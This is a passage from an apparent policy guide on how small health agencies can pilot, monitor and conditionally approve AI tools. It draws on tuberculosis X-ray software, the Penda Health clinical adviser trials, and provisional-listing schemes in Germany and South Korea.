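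An unseen run also shows how often the software gives no answer. In a 2020 study, Emma Beede and other Google researchers described the use of Google's tool for diabetic eye disease in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and in the first six months the tool rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse thought the photograph was good enough. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

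The pilot should include rejected images when calculating the share of cases found. If the software finds 90% of cases on the images it accepts but rejects 21% of images, only 71% of all cases will be found, unless someone examines the rejected ones. The pilot needs a rule for handling rejected images before it starts, such as a repeat X-ray followed by a sputum test.

A small pilot cannot show whether the software works equally well for everyone, so the stored X-rays are the better place to look for differences between groups of patients. The 12 products in Qin and colleagues' study generally did worse in older people, people with HIV and people who had previously had tuberculosis. Fehr and colleagues found no significant difference by HIV status for the one product they used, though more than 80% of the people with HIV in their survey were on treatment. If eight of the pilot's 20 cases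 had HIV and the software found seven, the interval for that group would run from about 53% to 98%.

### Setting the threshold on local data

*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, leaves the choice of threshold to the programme, because it depends on how many tests the laboratory can do and how many missed cases the country will accept. Each product needs its own threshold. In Qin and colleagues' sample, the median score of people with tuberculosis ranged from 0.45 for one product to 0.95 for another.

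| Place and software | Starting threshold | Later thresholds | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural South Africa, CAD4TB version 5 (0 to 100) | 60 | 25 | It missed most abnormal X-rays |
| Uganda, qXR version 3.2 (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.2, then 0.1 | Researchers wanted to use spare testing capacity |
| Manila, CAD4TB version 7 (0 to 100) | 25 | 28, then 32 | Laboratory capacity, and later staff views and results |

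The South African team took its first threshold from published studies. Among the first 1,090 people, the software flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that the radiologist judged abnormal. The researchers had to go back to 131 people they had sent home without a sputum test, and never reached 22 of them.

The Manila team wanted something more practical than a full calibration study, and a small programme could copy its method:

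1. They collected 641 X-rays from before the software arrived. Radiologists had referred 224 of these people, or 35%, for testing.
2. They ran the software on the images and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.
3. They worked out the laboratory's limit, which was 30 samples a day from up to 87 people screened, or about 35%.
4. They started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.
5. They checked the referral rate after two weeks and raised the threshold to 28, then raised it to 32 after about eight months.

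This method is cheap because it needs no sputum tests from people with low scores, but without those tests it cannot show how many cases the software misses. Matching the radiologists' referral rate does not correct the radiologists' mistakes either. The first adjustment relied on only 88 people, of whom the new threshold would have referred 29 instead of 33. After the last threshold increase, the share of screened people who tested positive fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Some of that drop may reflect a change in who came for screening, but some is probably due to missed tuberculosis.

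The ministry would have to choose a threshold for its pilot. Based on the Ugandan figures, and assuming that 0.1% of low scorers have the disease, the software would find about 16 of the 20 cases at a threshold of 0.5 and send about 120 people for a sputum test. At 0.1, it would find about 18 and send about 340. Finding the two extra cases would require about 220 more tests, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how else the laboratory would use those tests.

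The ministry should set the threshold on one group of patients and measure accuracy on another. If it used the same 20 cases for both, it would reach 90% sensitivity by setting the threshold at the 18th-highest score. One person's X-ray would then decide the national threshold, and the software would seem to pass. A collection like Lusaka's, with 289 cases, is just large enough to use half for each step.

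Setting separate thresholds by age and sex can wait, because in Uganda it raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% for the same number of false alarms. Rechecking the threshold after a software update is more urgent, because the scoring scale can change. In the South African survey, a threshold of about 40 in version 5 caught roughly as many cases as 47 or 48 in version 6.

### Letting staff use the scores

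Passing the unseen test shows that the software's scores are accurate, but patients may still be no better off, because staff may ignore the scores, people may not return for their results, or the clinic may run out of medicine. The next stage lets staff act on the scores under supervision, with rules for stopping early, and compares their patients with a similar group.

Comparing results before and after a tool is introduced is the easiest test but the least reliable, since a new nurse or a local outbreak could explain any change. Random allocation is better. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials that randomise clinicians or whole institutions. Randomising individual patients is often impractical because clinicians carry over what they learn from the software to patients treated without it.

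The outcome of the tuberculosis pilot should be the number of people who start treatment. Suppose staff use the software for 1,000 people and only ask the other 1,000 about symptoms. Each group would have about ten people with tuberculosis. Based on the South African survey, questions about symptoms would find about two of them, while the software might find nine. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in 15. Some of the nine would also never start treatment. In Uganda, about one in ten people asked for sputum did not provide it.

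### The Penda Health studies in Kenya

The best evidence on whether an AI adviser helps patients in a poorer country comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. During the visit, Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and shows the reply as a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to open a red warning before continuing, but they can reject the advice.

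*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors read a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the paper.

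In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same problem, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

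After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw figures showed the opposite, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. A ministry should choose the method of analysis before anyone sees the results, so that neither side can pick the figure it prefers.

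The trial shows how large a test of benefit has to be. To detect a fall in a rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which allows a 5% chance of a false positive and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers wanted to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which takes about 2,300 patients per group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each adds less information than a patient of a different clinician would. To account for this, the researchers multiplied the total by 1.5. They also allowed for 10% dropping out, which brings the total to about 7,700, and aimed for 9,000. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 36,000 patients. For a fall in deaths and hospital admissions from 0.4% to 0.3%, it would take more than 100,000, and the simulations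 that Agweyu and colleagues cite for rare events reached a similar figure.

The trial makes a large benefit unlikely in clinics like these, though a modest one is possible. Penda already audits its clinicians, so there may have been less to improve than in an ordinary public clinic. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4o. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer credited the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect, but a single success like this barely changes a failure rate of 2% and is weak evidence of the tool's average effect.

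Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the notes did find that officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Spending on antibiotics was also about $0.15 lower per patient, compared with a cost of $0.04 for the AI. This small saving excludes the cost of running and supervising the system.

### Who checks the advice

In an earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked trained doctors to review 1,469 records from the first version of AI Consult. The doctors judged the advice harmful in 115 records, and in 67 of those some or all of the harmful advice reached the final notes. The tool reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

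Soon after launch, Penda's own staff checked 99 pieces of advice and rated none of them harmful. If 7.8% of the advice was harmful, as the outside doctors found, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about one in 3,000. The two groups must have judged differently or seen different kinds of advice. A ministry should treat a company's internal audit only as a reason to begin a test.

The trial also raised doubts about whether clinicians are a reliable safeguard. Reviewers examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate. They also judged the officer's decision to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Most of the advice was good, so officers were presumably ignoring useful warnings in many of these cases.

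No device regulator supervised the trial, because Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that the product was outside its scope. Ethics reviewers, the county authorities and an independent safety board supervised it instead. They can protect trial participants, but they have no say over whether a clinic keeps using the tool afterwards.

### Better notes and better care in Nigeria and Rwanda

A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), suggests why better notes may not mean healthier patients. It involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano. For each of 660 patients, the health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A doctor saw the same patient separately and provided the treatment, so the AI's advice never affected a patient's care. The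 doctor later compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans led to no significant increase in the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the useful ones.

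Doctors who only read the notes can judge whether a plan fits what the health worker wrote down, but can't tell what the health worker missed. This weakens the Penda results on diagnostic errors, which also came from notes. The Nigerian study is limited because the health workers saw patients with more serious illness than they would normally handle alone, and because an error in the records system left usable blind ratings from the doctors for only 491 patients.

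A small country could still copy the design. Each patient provides both a plan made with AI and one made without it, so the study needs far fewer people than a trial with separate groups. It also puts nobody at risk from bad advice, and it checks the AI against someone who has examined the patient.

Evidence from Rwanda is at an earlier stage. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from community health workers and had experts mark answers to about 500 of them. All five AI models outscored local doctors and nurses. When researchers asked four of the models the questions in Kinyarwanda, scores fell by only 0.15 points out of 5. An AI answer cost less than half a cent, while a clinician's cost about $4 to $5.

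These marks are for single written answers, and the markers seemed to favour the AI's longer, more structured ones. Nurses had also removed any questions that lacked the necessary details. In practice, a health worker who forgets to mention that a child has stopped drinking would get a worse answer. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, planned a more realistic test using recordings of actual consultations between health workers and patients in two Rwandan districts.

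A language model for public clinics should therefore pass three kinds of test. It should first answer written local questions well, then improve local health workers' plans, as judged by a doctor who has seen the patient, and then go into a trial that measures patients' outcomes. The first test is cheap, and a tool that fails it should not go on to the others.

### What a small agency can hand to a university

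Much of this work needs no regulator. A research centre in Lusaka tested the tuberculosis software on stored X-rays, and doctors from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano reviewed the Nigerian plans. Marey and colleagues describe a teaching hospital in Ibadan, Nigeria, that uses locally validated AI for chest X-rays. The Borgen Project reports that the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation committed $60 million in February 2026 to evaluating health AI in poorer countries, including language models and software that reads scans.

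| Task | A university or research institute can | The agency must |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Draft it and calculate the number of cases | Approve the patients, the reference test and the pass mark |
| X-rays and samples | Collect them and apply for ethical approval | Check that they resemble the country's patients and machines |
| Running the software | Run it without giving the maker access to the images | Confirm that it is the version on sale |
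| Analysis | Calculate accuracy and its uncertainty | Check the count and the handling of rejected images |
| Decision | Report what happened | Decide whether the result is good enough, and for which clinics |

A statistician can estimate that a tool's sensitivity is between 84% and 94%, but the agency has to judge whether missing one case in ten is acceptable. That may be acceptable in a district with no radiologist but not in a hospital with two. The agency also has to check who pays the researchers and whether their contract lets them publish a bad result.

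In the five-assessor example, agreeing the test plan and deciding on the result took 27 staff days per tool. At least one assessor has to understand the statistics well enough to challenge the university.

That assessor should also ask for a spreadsheet with one row per person, showing the score, the sputum result and whether the software rejected the X-ray. Counting how many people with tuberculosis the software flagged and how many it missed takes about an hour for 2,000 rows. If the counts differ from those in the report, the researchers may have left out the rejected images or changed the threshold after seeing the results.

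## Protecting patients during the test

People in the tuberculosis pilot are asked for sputum they would not otherwise give, and in the later stage software can influence their treatment. Some protections must be in place before the first patient arrives, and others must continue until the last patient finishes treatment.

### Ethics review

Research differs from ordinary care in that it aims to produce knowledge for use beyond the patients involved. The pilot is research because the ministry will use results from 2,000 people to decide what to do in the rest of the country. An ethics committee should review it, even if the ministry calls it something else.

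Calling a test a sandbox can hide the need for independent review. The MHRA can say its real-world testing is not a clinical investigation, because the software's output never affects patients' care. If a ministry copied that wording for a test in which nurses act on the software's scores, patients would lose a review they need. That review might be the only independent one, since the device regulator may not be involved, as Kenya's was not with Penda Health's AI adviser.

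A ministry should send a proposed test to the committee if patients will experience anything different because of it, such as an extra sample or advice from the software, or if anyone will use the results to make decisions about other patients. A test on stored X-rays without names may need only a quick review, but the committee should decide that, because the ministry and the developer both want the test to start.

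People often avoid review because it is slow. The *Roadmap for regulatory and ethics approvals* (2025) attributes unwarranted delays in multinational trials to submitting plans to ethics committees and regulators one after the other. The agency and the committee can review the same file at the same time. If a university runs the test, a national committee is a better choice than the university's own, whose members would be judging their colleagues.

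### Consent where there is no other clinic

Consent means little if refusing the software means going without care. The ministry should therefore ensure that people who refuse still get the care the clinic offered before. In the pilot, they could answer questions about symptoms and give a sputum sample if they can produce one. A refugee camp with no radiologist may have no alternative to the software. In that case, the committee should treat consent as a weak protection and approve the test only if the risk is low and the patients in it stand to benefit.

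When a trial assigns whole clinics to use a tool, patients can't choose their clinic's method, but staff can still tell them about the tool. The UK's National Commission heard from more than 12,000 people, and *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* reports that people accept AI in their care if it is safe, humans oversee it and they know when it is in use. Patients elsewhere may not have the choice of doctors that these respondents have, but telling patients takes few resources anywhere.

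Children need a separate plan. Xu points out that they cannot question or refuse a wrong recommendation, and cites a test in which a general language model got about 83% of difficult paediatric cases wrong. Leaving children out altogether also has a drawback, because the data used to build these tools already contain too few of them. A ministry can start with adults and add children later, with a new accuracy test and a parent's consent.

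Consent usually fails at the registration desk, where a clerk collects signatures from a long queue. The agency can check by asking 20 patients on their way out whether they knew they could refuse. If none of the first 1,000 patients refused, that may also be a sign that they didn't know they could.

### Who pays for harm

Under EU law, a company remains liable for damage during a sandbox test, but patients elsewhere may have much weaker legal protection. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Xu reports that the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, that the law in many American states is unclear on this point, and that Commonwealth countries have generally not extended strict liability to software without a new statute. A patient in a country like Kenya might therefore have to prove that a foreign company was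 careless, when nobody in the country can inspect its software.

Responsibility may also shift to the clinic. If a hospital rewrites the instructions given to a language model or adds its own documents, the developer can argue that the hospital has created a different product. Xu proposes that the developer bear more liability the more independently a system works in practice. In one of Xu's hypothetical cases, staff accept 99% of a chatbot's "low-risk" ratings, so the chatbot effectively decides alone even though a clinician is nominally in charge. Xu acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposal, and a ministry can't wait for courts to adopt it.

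The agency's role in the test further complicates an injured patient's claim. The company can say that it followed a plan the agency approved, and the agency can say that it only supervised, while the patient still has hospital bills to pay. A compensation agreement avoids this if the company deposits money in the country, or buys insurance there, before the first patient joins. A panel outside the agency can then pay for injuries the tool probably contributed to, without deciding who was at fault. The ministry and the company can settle the final bill between them afterwards.

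The agreement should not ask patients to give up their right to sue. It should also name the person who approves each local change to the software, so that it is clear who is responsible for the change.

### Patients' data

Test data are valuable to developers, especially when they come from populations that earlier products have not covered. In *Implementing Regulatory Sandboxes for Digital Health Innovation in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Mkalama and Andanda, 2026), an investor in Nairobi describes looking for a business whose data would provide a way into the market. Mkalama and Andanda argue that foreign companies own most of the digital infrastructure African health systems use, which gives them influence over policy and leaves patients trading data for services. They propose that universities, companies and governments write the rules together, based on African values such as *ubuntu*, which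 emphasises people's dependence on one another. That could produce better rules, but a company that has already copied the data will be bound only by its contract and the law.

Contracts often state that the ministry owns the data, which does not by itself stop the company from using a copy. More specific terms would do so:

- The company may use the data for this test only, and needs separate permission to train other products on them.
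- Images stay in the country where possible. Tuberculosis software that runs on a laptop can read them in the clinic.
- Where notes must go to a foreign server, as they do with many language models, the clinic removes names first and the company keeps no copies.
- The ministry and the university keep a full set of results and can publish them.

Developers need permission before they train a model on patients' images, because deleting the images later does not remove what the model has learned from them. Refusing permission in every case would be a mistake, though, because software trained without local X-rays is likely to read them badly. A ministry could allow training if the developer agrees to supply the software to public clinics at a fixed low price.

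### A clinician's power to overrule the tool

Staff need to be able to reject the software's advice without losing time or having to justify themselves to the company. This protects patients only while staff check the advice properly, and they tend to check less carefully as they come to trust a tool. Checking is also weak from the first day if the person in charge lacks the training to recognise bad advice.

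The plan can allow for this by making it easy to overrule the software in the safer direction. A nurse should always be able to send someone for a sputum test after the software has cleared them. The nurse should need a second opinion by phone to skip the test for someone the software has flagged.

Drug doses need a limit enforced outside the AI. Xu describes a hypothetical case in which a language model recommends that a seven-kilogram infant receive an adult dose of an antibiotic that can damage hearing and kidneys, and a hurried clinician approves it. An ordinary program that compares each dose with the patient's weight and the national drug guide would have stopped the order, regardless of the model's explanation.

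For each use, the clinic should also record the software version, the information entered, the advice given and what the clinician did. Without this record, nobody can later tell whether the tool was wrong or the clinician ignored its advice.

### Reporting incidents

Staff should report errors they caught as well as those that reached patients, because a colleague may miss the same kind of error later. Reports should go to the regulator and the company at the same time. If they go only to the company, it decides which of its failures the regulator hears about.

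The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published shared terms and codes for adverse events in March 2026. An agency that uses them can compare its reports with those from other countries. Nurses don't need to learn the codes, since agency staff can add them to reports made by phone.

Even the UK has found its system for monitoring medical devices incomplete. Rules that took effect in June 2025 make incidents and trends easier to trace after a device is sold, according to the MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations*. A year later, the MHRA's sandbox team still advised the agency to consider stronger incident reporting for AI. It noted that the rules are designed for distinct, detectable changes in performance, while some AI systems change gradually and unnoticed.

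Reports alone will miss many errors, such as cases of tuberculosis that the software failed to flag. The agency also needs regular checks, such as having a second clinician review 20 random cases a week and tracking the share of people the software flags each week. If that share jumps from 17% to 30% in one clinic, someone should check the X-ray machine.

### When to pause the test

A stopping rule should set in advance the number of serious errors that will pause the test. Otherwise, once a patient has been injured, officials will have to decide whether to pause it while the developer argues that the injury was an exception.

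Suppose a ministry tests an AI adviser that suggests treatments to clinic staff. It can tolerate two serious errors per 1,000 uses and considers ten per 1,000 dangerous. In the first 500 uses, it should expect about one serious error at the tolerable rate and five at the dangerous rate. If each use has a chance *r* of a serious error, the chance of exactly *k* errors in *n* uses is

C(*n*, *k*) × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*)

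where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* uses out of *n*. A rule that pauses the test at the third error misses a dangerous tool if it makes none, one or two. With *n* = 500 and *r* = 0.01, those chances are 0.7%, 3.3% and 8.4%, or about 12% together.

| Pause at serious error number | Errors tolerated | Chance of missing a dangerous tool | Chance of pausing a tolerable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
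| 1 | 0 | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 1 | 4% | 26% |
| 3 | 2 | 12% | 8% |
| 4 | 3 | 26% | 2% |

Pausing at the second error is sensible for an agency that can investigate quickly. A needless pause takes about ten staff days, by the earlier estimate, and patients return to their usual care in the meantime. Where patients would otherwise have no care, the ministry might pause at the third error instead.

These figures hold only if someone notices every serious error. If staff report only half of them, the chance of missing a dangerous tool rises from 4% to 29% under the second-error rule, and from 12% to 54% under the third-error rule. A dangerous tool could then hurt several people while the agency has recorded only one or two errors.

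The ministry also has to define "serious error" and choose who classifies errors. At Penda Health, outside doctors found harmful advice where the company's staff had found none. If everything those doctors criticised had counted as serious, a rule that pauses the test at the second serious error would have done so after about 26 uses on average. A useful definition of a serious error is advice that could cause death, a hospital stay or permanent injury if someone followed it, as judged by a clinician whom the developer does not pay.

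Any death that the tool may have contributed to should pause the test immediately, whatever the count. The rule in the table also works poorly for tuberculosis software, because only about five of every 500 people screened would have the disease. Once tests on stored X-rays have ruled out the worst products, the ministry should count missed cases among people whose sputum tests positive for tuberculosis.

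### Change control plans

Developers will want to improve a tool during a year-long test, and a change control plan can allow for this. Under IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which international regulators agreed on in August 2026, a plan describes each change and its limits, explains how the maker will test and release it, and assesses the risks of the changes separately and together.

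The plan for the tuberculosis software might permit retraining on more X-rays from the machines already in use. The new version would have to find at least 90% of cases in a fixed set of stored images and flag no more healthy people than before. If it failed, the maker could not release it. Reading children's X-rays would be outside the plan because it changes the intended purpose. Changing the plan would generally require a new authorisation too.

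A 2022 US law explicitly allows the FDA to accept such plans (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). Britain's draft rules would require an approved body to agree to the plan first. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, the rules were expected to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027.

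IMDRF acknowledges that a plan for software changes makes the first review more complex, and suggests limiting how many changes it includes. An agency with only one assessor who can read a software study might accept a single type of change, or none. Freezing the software for the whole test, apart from urgent security fixes, is simpler and makes the results easier to interpret.

### When the developer updates a language model mid-test

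A freeze may be impossible for a product built on another company's language model, because that company can change or retire the model. In the MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies*, NHS England reports testing such a change in its discharge summariser. It replaced Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran both on synthetic notes. The new summaries were more complete and concise but less readable, apparently because they packed in more information.

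NHS England had said beforehand that no measure should get significantly worse. The new model failed by that standard, although many doctors might prefer a complete summary to a readable one. If a ministry wants to allow such trade-offs, it should say which ones before anyone sees the results. NHS England noted that the older model refused more requests, so the newer one might include notes on overdoses or self-harm that the older one had left out, and it recommended extra tests on these.

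Experts disagreed with NHS England about whether a change control plan should cover a new model at all. NHS England wrote such replacements into its plan, but participants in a February 2026 workshop thought most of them would fall outside one, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. They were more relaxed about small changes to the instructions given to a model. For a small agency the stricter view is safer, since it can't easily predict how a new model will behave. If the model changes during a test, the agency can follow these steps:

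1. Keep the old version running while the university tests the new one. If the old one is no longer available, return clinics to usual care.
2. Run both versions on the same stored cases, and have clinicians read the cases where they differ.
3. Apply the original pass mark.
4. If the new version passes, restart the count of uses and serious errors at zero, and report its results separately.

Restarting the count after an update matters because uses of the old version provide little evidence about the new one. If the update came after 300 uses and the test still ended at 500, the new version would be tested in only 200 uses. A rule that pauses the test at the third error would then miss a dangerous version about 68% of the time. The test should continue until the new version has had 500 uses of its own.

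Small losses can also add up. If each of five updates is allowed to lower accuracy by one percentage point, the last version could be five points worse than the original even if every update passed its comparison with the previous version. The university should also compare each update with the original.

An unannounced update is harder to catch. Each week the agency can run the same 50 stored cases through the model and look for an unusual change in the answers. A language model's answers vary even without an update, so the university needs to measure the normal variation before the test starts.

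### When the vendor withdraws

A ministry should expect that the company may leave. *Sustainable by Design* (Irihamye, Hadad and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 21 articles and seven expert reviewers, found that many digital health projects in poorer countries never get beyond a pilot. Unreliable funding, poor infrastructure and unclear regulation all contribute, and even companies in rich countries struggle to survive after a pilot. Services can also end suddenly, as Babyl's did in Rwanda.

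The contract should require several months' notice, patient records in a format other systems can read, and a list of people waiting for results. In the pilot, everyone the software has flagged still needs a sputum test, and everyone with tuberculosis needs the full course of treatment. The ministry should set aside money for this at the start, because a bankrupt company will not pay for it.

Clinics should keep using their old procedures on some days during the test, so that staff remember how to work without AI. Participants in the MHRA workshop warned that going back can be unrealistic once staffing and routines have adapted to AI.

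### Testing on poor populations

Critics charge that companies test unproven tools on poor people, who bear the risks, and then sell the finished product to richer people. They compare this to the worst drug trials run abroad and say that companies also gain patient data. A sandbox can make this practice look respectable. Mkalama and Andanda borrow the term "riskwashing" for making a technology seem acceptably safe whether or not it is, and they worry that sandboxes without transparency could do this.

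Defenders of sandboxes reply that many of these tools are already in use and that a supervised test is better than unsupervised use. The World Bank argues that a sandbox lets regulators test innovators' claims and prevent problems. Local testing can also help patients by exposing faults like those of Google's eye tool in Thai clinics. If poorer countries refused all such tests, they would be left with tools that companies had tested only on people elsewhere.

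South Africa is a good example of testing under local control. In November 2025, its medicines regulator and the health organisation PATH started a programme to decide how to evaluate mental health AI before it can be sold (PATH, 2025). The regulator leads the work and intends the rules to serve other African countries. But the British foundation Wellcome funds the programme, so foreign priorities may have influenced the choice of subject.

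The reply works well for chatbots that patients already use. It is much weaker for a new product, because without the test nobody in the country would be exposed to it. Even a test that leaves patients better off can be unfair if the company takes nearly all the benefit. A ministry can judge a particular proposal by asking:

- Does the tool address a health problem that is common here?
- Would an ethics committee in the company's own country allow the same test there?
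- If the tool passes, will public clinics be able to afford it, at a price already in the contract?
- Will the results be public, even if they are bad?

Tuberculosis software tested in Zambia for Zambian clinics could pass all four. A test in Lusaka of a sleep app that the company plans to sell only in the United States would fail the first and probably the third. The ministry should refuse that test even if the company pays generously.

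### Keeping the regulator independent

Supervising a test brings the regulator close to the developer. An assessor who has spent months helping a company design its study may find it hard to say that the product failed, partly because the failure would reflect on their own advice. The company also learns what will satisfy the agency, while its competitors do not. Mkalama and Andanda note that discussions between a regulator and a firm can be closed to consumers and other companies.

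A presentation published by Development Asia (2026) describes an overseeing authority separate from the team that runs a sandbox day to day, with duties of transparency and public accountability. An agency with five device assessors is too small to staff a second team, but it can have one assessor advise the developer and another make the decision. If only one person has the skills, it can ask a neighbouring country's regulator to decide. The adviser, who knows the product's weaknesses best, should give evidence but not vote.

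The agency should put its advice in writing and publish it, with any trade secrets removed, so that competitors get the same help. It should also bar staff from working for a company within a year or two of supervising it. This is a real sacrifice for underpaid specialists, so the ministry may have to raise their pay to get them to comply.

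## Granting conditional approval and ending the trial period

When a test ends, the agency has to refuse the tool, approve it, approve it with conditions, or extend the test to a stated date. If it does none of these, the tool will probably stay in clinics without anyone deciding that it should.

The agency should refuse approval when the tool missed a pass mark and the maker has no convincing way to fix the problem, and grant full approval when the tool met every mark and no open question would change the decision. An extension continues the test under the same limits on clinics and patients, so it suits a test that lost time for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as a broken X-ray machine. Conditional approval lets the maker sell beyond the test clinics, so the agency should grant it only if it can name the missing study and expects the maker to finish it.

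### How a conditional approval works

The approval document should state the permitted use, the study required of the maker, the passing result, and the deadline, because a condition such as "the maker will collect further data" is too vague to enforce. For tuberculosis X-ray software, it might allow use in ten districts for 12 months, on condition that a university measures accuracy in people with HIV and the software finds at least 90% of cases.

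The maker normally pays for the study, since it earns money from sales. Someone else should run it, because the maker could delay bad news until after the deadline. Short reports every three months that include the number of patients recruited let the agency see early if a study is failing.

The most important clause covers what happens if nobody acts by the deadline. In some systems the permission continues until the regulator revokes it, which requires opening a case, showing why the product should be withdrawn and perhaps defending the decision in court. Under automatic expiry, the permission ends on the deadline unless the maker has supplied the evidence and the agency has renewed it. An agency with five assessors will often be too busy to act, and automatic expiry then takes an unproven tool out of use by default.

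Automatic expiry can remove a good tool because the agency has a backlog. The document granting permission can allow an extension of up to three months if the maker filed a complete study on time. Without the three-month limit, a slow agency would turn the exception into an open-ended permission. The law should also say whether a maker can keep selling during an appeal. Expiry has to cover copies already in clinics. When the US removed Covid antibody tests from its official list, tests already sold stayed in circulation.

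### Germany's apps on prescription

Germany has one of the best-documented conditional schemes for health software. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe listed apps, called DiGA, which statutory health insurers pay for. The federal device agency, BfArM, has three months to check an app's data protection, technical quality and evidence of benefit. If a lower-risk app lacks evidence of benefit, its maker can get a provisional listing for 12 months, which BfArM can extend to 24. Makers of apps in the higher risk class IIb must prove benefit before listing. *The Italian landscape of digital therapeutics in a European context* reports that a maker can have a provisional listing only once, and must wait a year to reapply after a refusal.

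By the end of 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps, according to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association. Only 14 had shown a benefit at the start, and the other 60 entered provisionally. Of those 60, 34 became permanent, 16 lost their listing and 10 were still on trial. About one in five of the 34 kept its place only with a narrower scope.

Most of the successful apps needed an extension. Trials lasted 20 months on average. Only four of the 34 successful apps finished within 12 months, and 17 took 24 months or longer. *Digital Health Applications (DiGAs) on a Fast Track*, an earlier count up to July 2024, found that a third of the apps needed exactly two years.

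Courts can weaken even a firm deadline. BfArM removed sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, after 24 months because it saw no proven benefit. The maker went to court, and an interim order put the app back on the list. Insurers paid the maker's price of €690 for over three years. The company went into insolvency proceedings in February 2025, so insurers will probably never recover more than €10 million. A higher court's decision led to the app's final removal in January 2026.

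The payment rules make insurers likely to lose money on apps that fail. A maker sets its own price for the first year, and insurers can't reclaim that money. A negotiated price applies from the 13th month, but insurers can't negotiate it until the trial ends. If the trial runs longer than a year, they keep paying the maker's price and claim the difference back afterwards. Makers' prices averaged €544 and negotiated prices €227. Insurers can't recover the roughly €7.5 million they paid in the first year for apps that later lost their listing. More than €25 million in repayment claims for those apps is also at risk, because nine makers had declared insolvency by the end of 2025.

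The insurers, who have an interest in paying less, want to abolish provisional listing. The industry association, SVDGV, sees the same record differently. Its *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) points out that every permanently listed app has submitted randomised trials. This is a good result for a scheme that starts without proof, and it does not contradict the insurers' complaint, which is mostly about what they paid for apps before their trials finished or failed.

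Germany's record is better evidence about deadlines than about AI. According to the insurers' report, apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt from certain price ceilings, but the report does not give their number. More than half of the listed apps treat mental illness, many of them with structured therapy courses.

### South Korea's early entry

In South Korea, a new medical technology normally needs device approval and then a separate assessment of its safety and effectiveness. Including the final insurance decision, the process could take up to 490 days. Early-entry schemes let hospitals use a low-risk technology and charge patients for it before the second assessment. The device regulator has already approved the product by then, so the missing evidence is about whether using it helps. According to MDREX, a consultancy, the conditions of one scheme include written consent from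 patients and reports on usage. Permission under that scheme lasts two years and can be extended once for two more.

Between July 2016 and October 2024 the health ministry registered 87 early-entry technologies, including AI that predicts how patients will fare or helps doctors read scans. Only 10 later dropped out and 77 remained in force, according to Asia Economy's *The New Health Technology Assessment System*. These figures don't show how many of the 77 had met their conditions.

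Part of the explanation may be that the deadline applies to the scheme, not the product. Seo Joonbum, a professor at Asan Medical Center in Seoul, told the newspaper that a provider can bill patients for three years under one scheme and, if rejection looks likely, switch to another and bill them for four more.

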